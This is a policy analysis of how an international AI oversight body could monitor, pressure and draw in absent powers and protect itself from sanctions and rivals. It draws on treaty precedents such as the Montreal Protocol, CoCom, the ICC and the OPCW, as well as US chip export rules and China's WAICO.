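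Before publishing a graded finding, the director-general should send the draft to the non-member and allow about three weeks for a reply, or a few days in an emergency. The non-member could offer records or a visit, but the body should accept a visit only if its inspectors can choose what they see. The body should publish the reply in full beside the finding. Silence should not raise the grade, because a non-member has never promised to answer. For the same reason, the report should describe the activity without calling it a violation.

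The director-general should sign the technical report, and the council should have no power to edit it. The council can then decide in a separate document whether to seek talks, restrict chip sales or do nothing. In January 2016, CTBTO's analysts called North Korea's latest test a man-made explosion. The Preparatory Commission's chairman, a diplomat, said the signals were "most likely caused by a nuclear test" (CTBTO, 2016). His judgement was reasonable, and because the two statements were separate, readers could see how far it went beyond the measurements.

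The test-ban treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was nuclear. Many states could not judge evidence about AI chips on their own, so an AI secretariat should give its own graded conclusion and publish corrections in the same place. The CTBTO did this with a second signal that came about eight minutes after North Korea's 2017 test. Its analysts first said only that the signal was not an explosion, then added in April 2018 that it was consistent with the collapse of the underground cavity.

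## Drawing the absent power into co-operation or membership

Monitoring an absent power from outside gives the body information but no commitments. Members who want commitments often begin by restricting exports to the absent power or imports from it, since they don't need its permission to do so. They can also work with it on particular tasks while it stays out, and set in advance the terms on which it could join.

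### How large a penalty has to be

In the ten-state model of participation, a state that exercises restraint gives up 3.5 and brings each of the ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state therefore gains 2.5 by leaving a group of all ten, so a penalty above 2.5 on each outsider makes full membership stable. Members could, for example, boycott an outsider's goods or refuse to sell it a component it needs.

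A smaller penalty changes nobody's decision. For example, an outsider facing four members gets 4. If they impose a penalty of 2, it gets 2, which is still more than the 1.5 it would get as the fifth member.

In practice the penalty would probably grow with the number of members, because losing access to nine markets hurts more than losing access to four. Suppose each member's boycott adds 0.4 to the penalty for an outsider.

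| Members already showing restraint | Total penalty on an outsider | Outsider gets by staying out | Outsider gets by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

An outsider does slightly better by staying out when the group has six members, but it does better by joining once there are seven, and each new member adds to the pressure on the remaining outsiders. A group of seven could still lose a member, because a state that left would face only six boycotts. A group of eight would hold together and grow to ten, so founders could write a treaty that takes effect, along with its trade limits, at the eighth ratification.

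Members could reward one another instead of penalising outsiders. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's suggestion that participants in a climate agreement give each other trade benefits that others do not get. In the model, a members-only benefit above 2.5 has the same effect as a penalty of that size. But members have to keep paying for a reward after everyone has joined, whereas a penalty costs nothing once no outsiders are left.

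### Costs, retaliation and powers too large to penalise

The model assumes that states lose nothing by imposing the penalty, but a real boycott costs them sales and supplies. They avoid these losses if the threat alone persuades the outsider to join, but if it refuses, they must either accept the losses or back down.

Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied the threat of an embargo in a numerical model of the world economy, with two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and in the environmental damage they suffered. Depending on these differences, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases the embargo would have kept every country in the agreement, but the threat to impose it was not credible. Payments between members could sometimes make the threat credible.

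Retaliation weakens members' reasons to stay. Suppose nine states are members, they impose a penalty of 3 on outsiders, and the absent power's retaliation reduces each member's payoff by 0.6. A member then gets 9 − 3.5 − 0.6 = 4.9. It would get more by leaving, 8 − 3 = 5, if the absent power then spared it. The threat is realistic, since in 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

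Some powers are also too large to penalise effectively. To work, a penalty must exceed the outsider's losses from its own restraint minus its gains from that restraint. For the states in the model, this threshold is 2.5. If a leading AI power would lose 20 through restraint, the threshold would be 19, but it would lose only 3.6 from boycotts by all nine other states. A government that expects AI to decide its military position could easily put its losses from restraint as high as 20.

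A large economy may not suffer the full penalty for staying out, because members want to keep trading with it. The Basel Convention bars members from trading hazardous waste with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement with suitable safeguards. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it. It can still trade waste with its main partners because it has separate agreements with Canada, Mexico and other industrial countries.

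### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

Trade limits on non-members are meant to give outsiders a reason to join and to prevent free-riding, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution. The limits can prevent free-riding even if nobody joins because of them.

The Montreal Protocol required members to cut their production and use of substances that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, which were common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. Without trade limits, producers could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there, a problem known as leakage.

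The negotiators planned the trade limits in steps. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Members also listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air-conditioners and fire extinguishers, and agreed to stop importing those from non-members. The last step would have covered goods made with CFCs but not containing them, including much of the world's electronics.

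A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it followed the treaty's limits. The restrictions therefore put pressure on a state to change its conduct, whether or not it was willing to join.

South Korea offers the best evidence that the trade limits changed a country's decision about joining. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korean factories supplied 36% of the chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have supplied all of them. Adapting was also expected to cost much more than the aid on offer. But Korea had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. Korea joined the treaty in 1992.

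The members never carried out that threat, because their technical panel advised in 1993 that detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost far more than it was worth. Korea had joined by then, so the threat may have worked partly because nobody yet knew that it was impractical.

India and China were less responsive to trade pressure and made it clear that they would join only with adequate financial help. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. They set its first budget at $160 million for 1991–93, with $80 million more to cover India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The OECD concluded that the fund was critical to getting these two in, after which the shrinking market outside the treaty gave almost every other country a reason to follow. It considered the effects of money and trade impossible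 to separate. Still, the timing suggests that trade limits were not enough by themselves, because they had been in the text since 1987 and few developing countries joined in the three years before the fund.

Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. China's consumption of the main chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled, which the treaty allowed. DeSombre (2000) warned in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the way the treaty had enticed large developing countries to join might ultimately lead them to refuse to phase the chemicals out. The same offer would be riskier for an AI body, because ten years is a very long time in AI development.

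Other conditions helped too. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available. According to DeSombre, American manufacturers wanted international limits so that foreign competitors would face the same rules they did. American AI companies might support a treaty for that reason if they already faced strict rules at home, but they have no substitute to sell in place of their most capable models.

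### Chemical sales to non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits members' trade with non-members according to how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. It has banned this trade in the most dangerous group of chemicals since it took effect in April 1997, and in the second group since April 2000. The second group includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Members may sell the third group, which industry uses in bulk, to a non-member if its government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes.

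These trade limits seem to have influenced the United States. Its chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to approve the treaty before it took effect, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but it was enough to bring a powerful lobby behind the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. Senators also had other reasons to approve it, since ratifying late would have meant no American inspectors and no seat on the first Executive Council. It is therefore hard to say how much the trade limits contributed.

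The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on chemical trade with non-members have not brought in the states that stayed out for security reasons. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt ties its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons, and access to restricted chemicals such as thiodiglycol is unlikely to change that. Syria joined in 2013 while the United States was threatening to bomb it.

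Trade limits can also hit a government that is not allowed to join. Taiwan is not a member of the Montreal Protocol or the Chemical Weapons Convention, because most states do not recognise it. It still cut its use of CFCs in line with the ozone treaty. An AI body with similar trade limits would have to make an exception for Taiwan, or its members would be boycotting their main supplier of advanced chips. The body could follow the Montreal rule, which lets an outsider keep trading if it proves that it complies.

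### CoCom, 1950–1994

The Western powers' main experience of denying technology to a rival came through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. They agreed not to sell anything on the lists to the Soviet Union, its allies or China without permission. Each government issued its own export licences and prosecuted its own offenders.

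A government that wanted to allow a particular sale could ask for an exception, naming the buyer and the intended use. Any other member could block the request. For much of the 1970s the members approved most requests, many of them from the United States on behalf of its own exporters. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington began to refuse nearly all exceptions for Soviet buyers. The unanimity rule also let any one member block an addition to the lists.

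The United States sometimes asked the other members to give up more trade than they thought worthwhile. During the Korean War the members adopted a longer list of restricted goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain stopped applying the longer list in 1957, and most of the others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European companies that used American technology not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments wanted the contracts to go ahead, and Reagan lifted the order within five months.

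The best-known leak began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could make submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model that did not need CoCom's approval. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, and it became public in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. CoCom had no inspectors to visit the shipyard or check the machines before they left Japan.

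CoCom probably delayed Soviet progress in computing, but the size of the delay is uncertain because Soviet spies also obtained a great deal of Western technology. CoCom was never meant to persuade Moscow to accept oversight, and it set no condition that the Soviet Union could meet to end the restrictions.

The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia from the start. Member governments agree on common lists of controlled goods and technologies and tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but they cannot veto one another's exports. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block new controls, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western members have had to adopt some controls outside the arrangement.

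### Pax Silica and the American chip rules

When the United States launched its Pax Silica supply-chain project in December 2025, it said it did not mean to isolate any country (VOA, 2026). On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience but none on inspection.

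Pax Silica is looser than CoCom. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) refers to co-operation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what to license. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the Norway-Finland call in September, so some governments evidently see no conflict between securing supplies with Washington and asking for an international institution that Washington opposes.

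The American government's own chip rules have more force. On the day of the declaration, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a new rule on renting computing power. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same chips in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

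Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore restricts far smaller users than an AI body would probably want to inspect.

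Suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are. If the operator cannot or will not say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The records from these checks would be useful to an AI body if governments shared them, but under the rule no official visits the data centre to see what its chips are doing. The checks also concern a customer's nationality rather than the danger of its model, so an American company could train a model above any proposed safety limit without breaching them.

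The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. Washington announced these limits on the same day that Singapore signed a declaration on trusted supply chains. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister had said shortly before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If a member of an AI body collected that information, it would already have part of what inspectors need.

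| Restriction | What outsiders lose | How an outsider can end it | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products | Join, or prove compliance | States report their own data |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purchases of certain chemicals | Join | OPCW inspectors, in member states |
| CoCom | Listed arms, nuclear items and technology | No agreed way | National licensing officials |
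| American chip rules | The best chips and large amounts of rented computing | No agreed way, though officials can license a sale | Suppliers and American officials |

A penalty can persuade a state to join only if joining would end it. The chip rules offer China no such exchange, so they may slow Chinese developers without making Beijing more willing to accept inspectors. They may also weaken future penalties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

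Whether an AI body could use supply as an inducement depends on which power is absent. If China stayed out and the United States joined, members could offer chips in return for inspections. If the United States stayed out, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still control essential machines and memory chips, but they depend on American technology and military protection and would probably not join a boycott. European members could more plausibly restrict the sale of uninspected models in their own markets, and some AI proposals would instead tie such limits to the certification of national regulators. Russia buys most of its advanced chips abroad, so members could hurt it more easily, but sanctions over Ukraine already deny it those chips. Members would have to offer to lift some of the sanctions, which most European governments would refuse to do for an AI agreement.

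### American work with the League of Nations on opium

A power that wants a body's work done may help it for years without joining. The United States campaigned for international drug control before the First World War and ratified the Hague Opium Convention of 1912. The League of Nations took over supervision of that treaty in 1920, but the United States never joined the League.

From 1923, American representatives attended the League's advisory committee on opium as consultants. They wanted stricter rules than most members did. In February 1925 they walked out of a conference in Geneva because the other governments would not agree to limit opium production to medical and scientific needs. The remaining governments finished the treaty, which created the Permanent Central Opium Board. The board collected each country's drug statistics and could ask for an explanation if a country seemed to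 be stockpiling too much.

The United States never joined the 1925 treaty, but it sent the Board its statistics, and an American, Herbert May, was one of the Board's first members. The drafters had made this easier by filling the Board with independent experts instead of government delegates, so May could serve without committing Washington to anything.

In 1931 the United States helped negotiate another treaty, which it ratified the next year. The treaty limited the manufacture of narcotic drugs to estimated medical needs, and a supervisory body made estimates even for states that had not joined. Before exporting five kilograms or more of a drug to a country outside both treaties, a member had to check with the Board that the shipment would not take that country over its estimate. During the Second World War, the drug bodies ran part of their work from Washington.

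An AI body could copy the independent board and the check on large exports. Chip suppliers in member states could report a non-member's large orders to the secretariat, which would compare them with what it knew of that country's data centres. The friendly relationship would be harder to copy. The United States worked with the opium bodies because it wanted more control than they could provide, whereas the Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle.

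### The US-China AI channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety with each other while staying out of other governments' declarations. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The two accounts are compatible because the governments had announced a plan for a channel without settling how it would work.

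Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the governments planned rapid warnings about serious incidents and would discuss how to assess advanced models before companies released them. The channel was not yet working a few days later. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that senior officials had so far mostly contacted one another directly.

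Donald Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not announce that the channel had opened. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is weaker than September's promise to establish one. The American rule on rented computing took effect on the day of the meeting, and China had already warned that it would take countermeasures.

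After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

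A working channel would still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick warning could keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel would not help the victim check whether the warning was true, and other countries would learn of an incident only if Washington or Beijing told them.

An AI body could offer to extend the arrangement without asking either power to join. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated a separate treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires states to warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident could affect. States can join the treaty without being IAEA members. A similar AI treaty could let the United States and China send their warnings to the body's secretariat as well as to each other. The treaty would have to define a serious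 incident, which the two governments have not yet done in public.

### China at the IAEA and the United States at the Seabed Authority

The government in Taiwan held China's place in the IAEA until December 1971, when the agency's Board of Governors recognised Beijing instead. Beijing did not apply for membership until 1983, when it was planning its first nuclear power stations and wanted foreign reactors. It became a member on 1 January 1984.

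China wanted to be treated as a leading nuclear power, with a designated seat on the IAEA's Board. Joining required little of China, because the IAEA's Statute does not make members accept inspections of all their nuclear activities and China already had nuclear weapons. In 1985 it offered to open some civilian facilities to inspectors, and an agreement on this took effect in 1989. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The easy terms of entry may have helped China get used to the system and accept more of it later, although its growing foreign trade and its wish for American nuclear technology also encouraged this.

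The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the counter-example. It created the International Seabed Authority to license and supervise mining in the deep seabed beyond national control. The Reagan administration refused to sign in 1982, mainly because the mining rules limited production, required the transfer of mining technology and did not assure the United States a seat on the Authority's council.

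Other governments met most of these objections in July 1994, shortly before the convention took effect. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfers. They also reserved a council seat for the state with the largest economy on the date the convention took effect, which was the United States. President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that October, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas the Authority regards as its own.

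The concessions helped to bring in Britain, Germany and Japan, but the members made them before the United States had promised anything. US membership also needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, where 34 senators can block a treaty that the president supports. China's leaders faced no such obstacle in deciding to join the IAEA. Founders who negotiate with Washington should therefore find out early what the Senate would accept, or look for commitments that a president can make alone, knowing that the next president could withdraw them.

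### Writing the terms of accession in advance

Joining a treaty after its founding, known as accession, can take many years if the founders leave the terms open. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a state join on whatever terms it can agree with the existing members. China applied to rejoin the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and did not become a WTO member until December 2001. Such talks also let every member demand something for itself.

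A founding treaty can settle most of what a late joiner is likely to ask for.

| Request | Earlier example | Possible term for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| A council seat | China's designated seat at the IAEA | A named seat that the power can claim by notification |
| Time to adapt | Ten extra years for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol | A short transition, counted from the treaty's start so that delay earns no extra time |
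| Financial help | $80 million in the ozone fund to cover India and China | Aid that the power receives only after joining, with an expiry date |
| Protection for past conduct | ICC jurisdiction that normally starts when a state joins | A duty to declare existing large models, without punishment for training them |
| Changes to existing rules | The seabed concessions of 1994 | Acceptance of the rules on joining, with the usual right to propose amendments |

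Fixed terms may not satisfy a power whose main objection is that it had no part in writing the rules. The Soviet Union stayed out of the War Crimes Commission but joined the Nuremberg prosecution, which it had helped to design. Founders could offer an absent power one review conference within a year of its joining, where members would have to consider its proposals but could reject them. That would give it a hearing without letting it delay the body's work from outside.

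A council member's powers should depend on inspection. China sat on the IAEA's Board for about five years before its own inspection agreement took effect. In an AI body, a new member with large data centres could use such a period to vote on other states' cases and learn how inspectors work. It could take its seat and speak as soon as it joins, but should get its vote only after inspectors have checked its first declaration.

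## Protecting the body against obstruction, sanctions and a rival organisation

A power that declines every offer of membership may ignore the body or try to weaken it. The United States has sanctioned ICC judges, and Russia has sentenced some of the court's judges to prison. Russia also used its Security Council veto to end an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. China has founded an AI organisation that could draw states away from the one Norway and Finland want.

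### How the ICC reaches citizens of non-members

Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the ICC can hear a case if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's citizen. A non-member can also accept the court's authority by declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined in 2025. Neither condition applies when the Security Council refers a case.

Afghanistan joined the International Criminal Court in 2003. If an American interrogator tortured a prisoner there, the crime would meet the court's territorial condition, although the United States never joined. In 2017 the Prosecutor asked to investigate allegations of this kind, including some about secret CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which are all members. Judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin on the same basis in March 2023, over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

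American governments of both parties have argued that a treaty among other states cannot give the International Criminal Court power over Americans. The court answers that it tries individuals and imposes no duty on their government. By joining, Afghanistan delegated to the court its own authority over crimes committed on Afghan territory.

Agreements about troops raise a more difficult objection. Afghanistan had promised that only American authorities would try American soldiers, so critics asked how it could give the court a power that it had agreed not to use. In March 2020 the court's appeal judges authorised the Afghan investigation anyway. They put off the problem, saying such agreements could matter later if the court asked a state to hand somebody over.

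The United States also has a political objection that legal argument cannot fully answer. When soldiers are accused of carrying out official policy, the judges are in effect examining a government that had no vote in choosing them. As a safeguard, the court must stand aside if the United States genuinely investigates its own people. Washington has also been inconsistent. President Biden called the warrant for Putin justified, although Russia is not a member either.

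An AI body would face the same objection if it investigated an American or Chinese developer over harm that a model caused in a member state.

### The 2002 law and the immunity agreements

In August 2002, a month after the Rome Statute took effect, President Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act. The law forbids American authorities to help the International Criminal Court in most cases. It also lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and some allied personnel whom the court detains, so critics call it the Hague Invasion Act. It originally also cut off military aid to the court's members unless they promised not to surrender Americans, but exempted NATO countries and some other allies.

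Article 98 of the Rome Statute bars the International Criminal Court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain agreements with another country. Many of the drafters had in mind the usual agreements about troops stationed abroad, but the Bush administration used the clause to seek agreements protecting all American citizens. It eventually signed about 100 of them. European Union governments concluded in September 2002 that a member of the court would breach its duties by signing the American draft.

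In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to about 35 countries that had not signed agreements promising not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were among those that still refused. American commanders then complained that the cuts were damaging their relations in Latin America and leaving room for China. By 2008 Congress had removed the restrictions on military aid. The court has never charged an American, so nobody has tested the agreements.

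An AI charter with a similar exception would likewise allow the absent power to press each member to sign an agreement keeping inspectors away from its own companies' data centres. Founders could prevent this by limiting the exception to agreements already in force and listing them in an annex.

### American sanctions on judges and prosecutors

In June 2020 Donald Trump authorised sanctions on court officials involved in investigating Americans. That September his administration sanctioned the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior member of her staff, Phakiso Mochochoko. Biden ended these sanctions in April 2021.

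Five months later the next Prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and give lower priority to other suspects, including Americans. He cited limited resources and the gravity of the crimes. The sanctions had already ended, so it is hard to show that they influenced him, but his decision gave Washington much of what it wanted.

Trump issued a new order in February 2025. The court had issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member, but the court treats Palestine as one.

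| Listed in 2025 | Officials | Washington's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Prosecutor Karim Khan | The Israeli warrants |
| June | Judges Solomy Balungi Bossa and Luz Ibáñez Carranza | The 2020 ruling on Afghanistan |
| June | Judges Reine Alapini-Gansou and Beti Hohler | The Israeli warrants |
| August | Judge Kimberly Prost | The 2020 ruling on Afghanistan |
| August | Judge Nicolas Guillou; deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang | The Israeli warrants |
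| December | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | A ruling against an Israeli appeal |

A US sanctions listing freezes whatever the person owns in the United States and forbids American companies to serve them. The effects reach beyond the United States because European banks need access to dollars and most card companies are American. Banks often drop a listed customer even when no law in their own country requires it. Guillou, who is French, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

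The sanctions also exposed the court's dependence on American software. AP reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that British banks had blocked his accounts. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Both claims could be true, because Microsoft's statement was about the court as a whole, not Khan's email. That October the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

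According to AP, six senior officials had left the court over fears of sanctions, and some organisations that help it find evidence and witnesses had stopped working with it. Lawyers warned the court's American staff that they risked arrest if they went home. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine granted two American human rights advocates some relief, ruling that the order probably violated their freedom of speech.

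The International Criminal Court kept working after Trump ordered sanctions against it. Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte on its warrant a month after the order, and in October 2025 its judges convicted a Sudanese militia leader of crimes in Darfur. Two of the judges already on the sanctions list must have known the consequences of ruling against Israel, but the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant stayed in force through 2025.

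By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven officials of the International Criminal Court but not the court itself. Sanctioning the whole court would be much more damaging, since banks, insurers and software companies might all refuse to deal with it. Reuters reported that December that American officials wanted the court to drop its Israeli investigation, formally close its Afghan investigation of Americans and change its statute so that it could not prosecute Trump. The court's officials could not have made the last change themselves, because such an amendment needs ratification by seven-eighths of the members, then 110 of 125. A demanding amendment rule can therefore protect a body, because its officials cannot give up its powers under pressure.

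### Russia's cases against the same court

Three days after the International Criminal Court announced its warrant for Putin, Russian investigators opened a criminal case against the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and three judges. Russia later put them and several colleagues on its wanted list. In April 2023 Russia also made helping to enforce the decisions of international bodies to which it does not belong a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

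In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan in his absence to 15 years in prison and eight judges to terms of three and a half to 15 years. Khan and two of the judges, Ibáñez Carranza and Alapini-Gansou, were also under American sanctions.

The Russian sentences disrupt the officials' daily lives less than the American sanctions do, because few European banks or companies would act on a Russian sentence. They mainly restrict travel, because the officials have to avoid Russia and any country that might hand them over. Members can help by promising not to arrest or extradite the body's staff for their official work.

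Espionage is a less visible threat. In 2022 the Netherlands turned away a Russian military intelligence officer who had used an invented Brazilian identity to get an internship at the International Criminal Court. An intruder broke into the court's computers in September 2023. The court described the attack as espionage but did not say who was behind it.

The Rome Statute makes it an offence to intimidate the court's officials or retaliate against them for their work. The court has not charged any of the American or Russian officials responsible for these measures. It would have little chance of arresting them, and a charge against an American official would probably lead to more sanctions.

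### Russia's veto and the chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's existing fact-finding team there could establish only whether an attack had taken place. The joint investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. In October 2017 they concluded that the government had also used sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people.

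The investigators' mandate ran out in November, and only the Security Council could extend it. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, vetoed three attempts in less than a month. The last would have extended the investigation by just 30 days, and 12 of the 15 Council members voted for it. Russia complained, fairly, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had used samples collected by others, but ending the investigation did not improve the evidence.

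Russia has no veto at the OPCW. On 27 June 2018 a special session of its members voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 77%. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 193 members, the decision would have needed 129 votes and failed.

Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow the OPCW to assign blame and that only the Security Council could grant that power. Britain and its allies argued that the members' general authority to promote compliance was enough. The convention does not clearly settle the point. Russia and its supporters then voted against the budget for the new investigators and lost 99 to 27.

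The new team issued its first report in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the joint investigation ended, and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Neither organisation had named a perpetrator in the interim. The team's report on the attack at Douma, which killed 43 people in April 2018, did not appear until January 2023. Syria refused to let the investigators in, so they worked from earlier samples, satellite images and interviews conducted elsewhere. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15.

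The OPCW could take over the investigations because it had its own treaty, staff and budget. An AI body would be in a similar position if it used UN services but did not need the Security Council to renew its mandate. Its founders should also state in the charter that investigators may name those responsible, so that members avoid the argument OPCW members had over this in 2018.

Russia's opposition went beyond votes. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

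### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists representatives from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

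The organisation has a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) sets out the agreement's main rules.

| Subject | Rule in the founding agreement |
|---|---|
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Meeting of the Council | At least two-thirds of all members must attend |
| Decisions | Consensus; if that fails, two-thirds of members present and voting |
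| New members | Any state, with the Council's approval |
| Money | Yearly contributions, approved donations and income from projects |
| Leaving | At least one year's notice |
| Subject matter | Civilian AI only |

With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend a Council meeting. Magliveras says that 13 votes could then carry a decision, but a two-thirds majority of 20 is 14. He also warns that if only three states had ratified, two could meet and one could decide. One state could decide only if the other abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes is two. His broader point is sound, because a few governments could adopt the budget and the first rules before most signatories had ratified.

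China has used such a low threshold before. The International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, another Chinese project, began work in 2025 after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela ratified its statute, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. Nicaragua and Venezuela have also signed the WAICO agreement. China's legislature ratified it in November 2026, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). The spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying, so the agreement probably still lacked the three ratifications it needed.

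Membership grew quickly. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 states: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Later reports give 38. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any European Union country.

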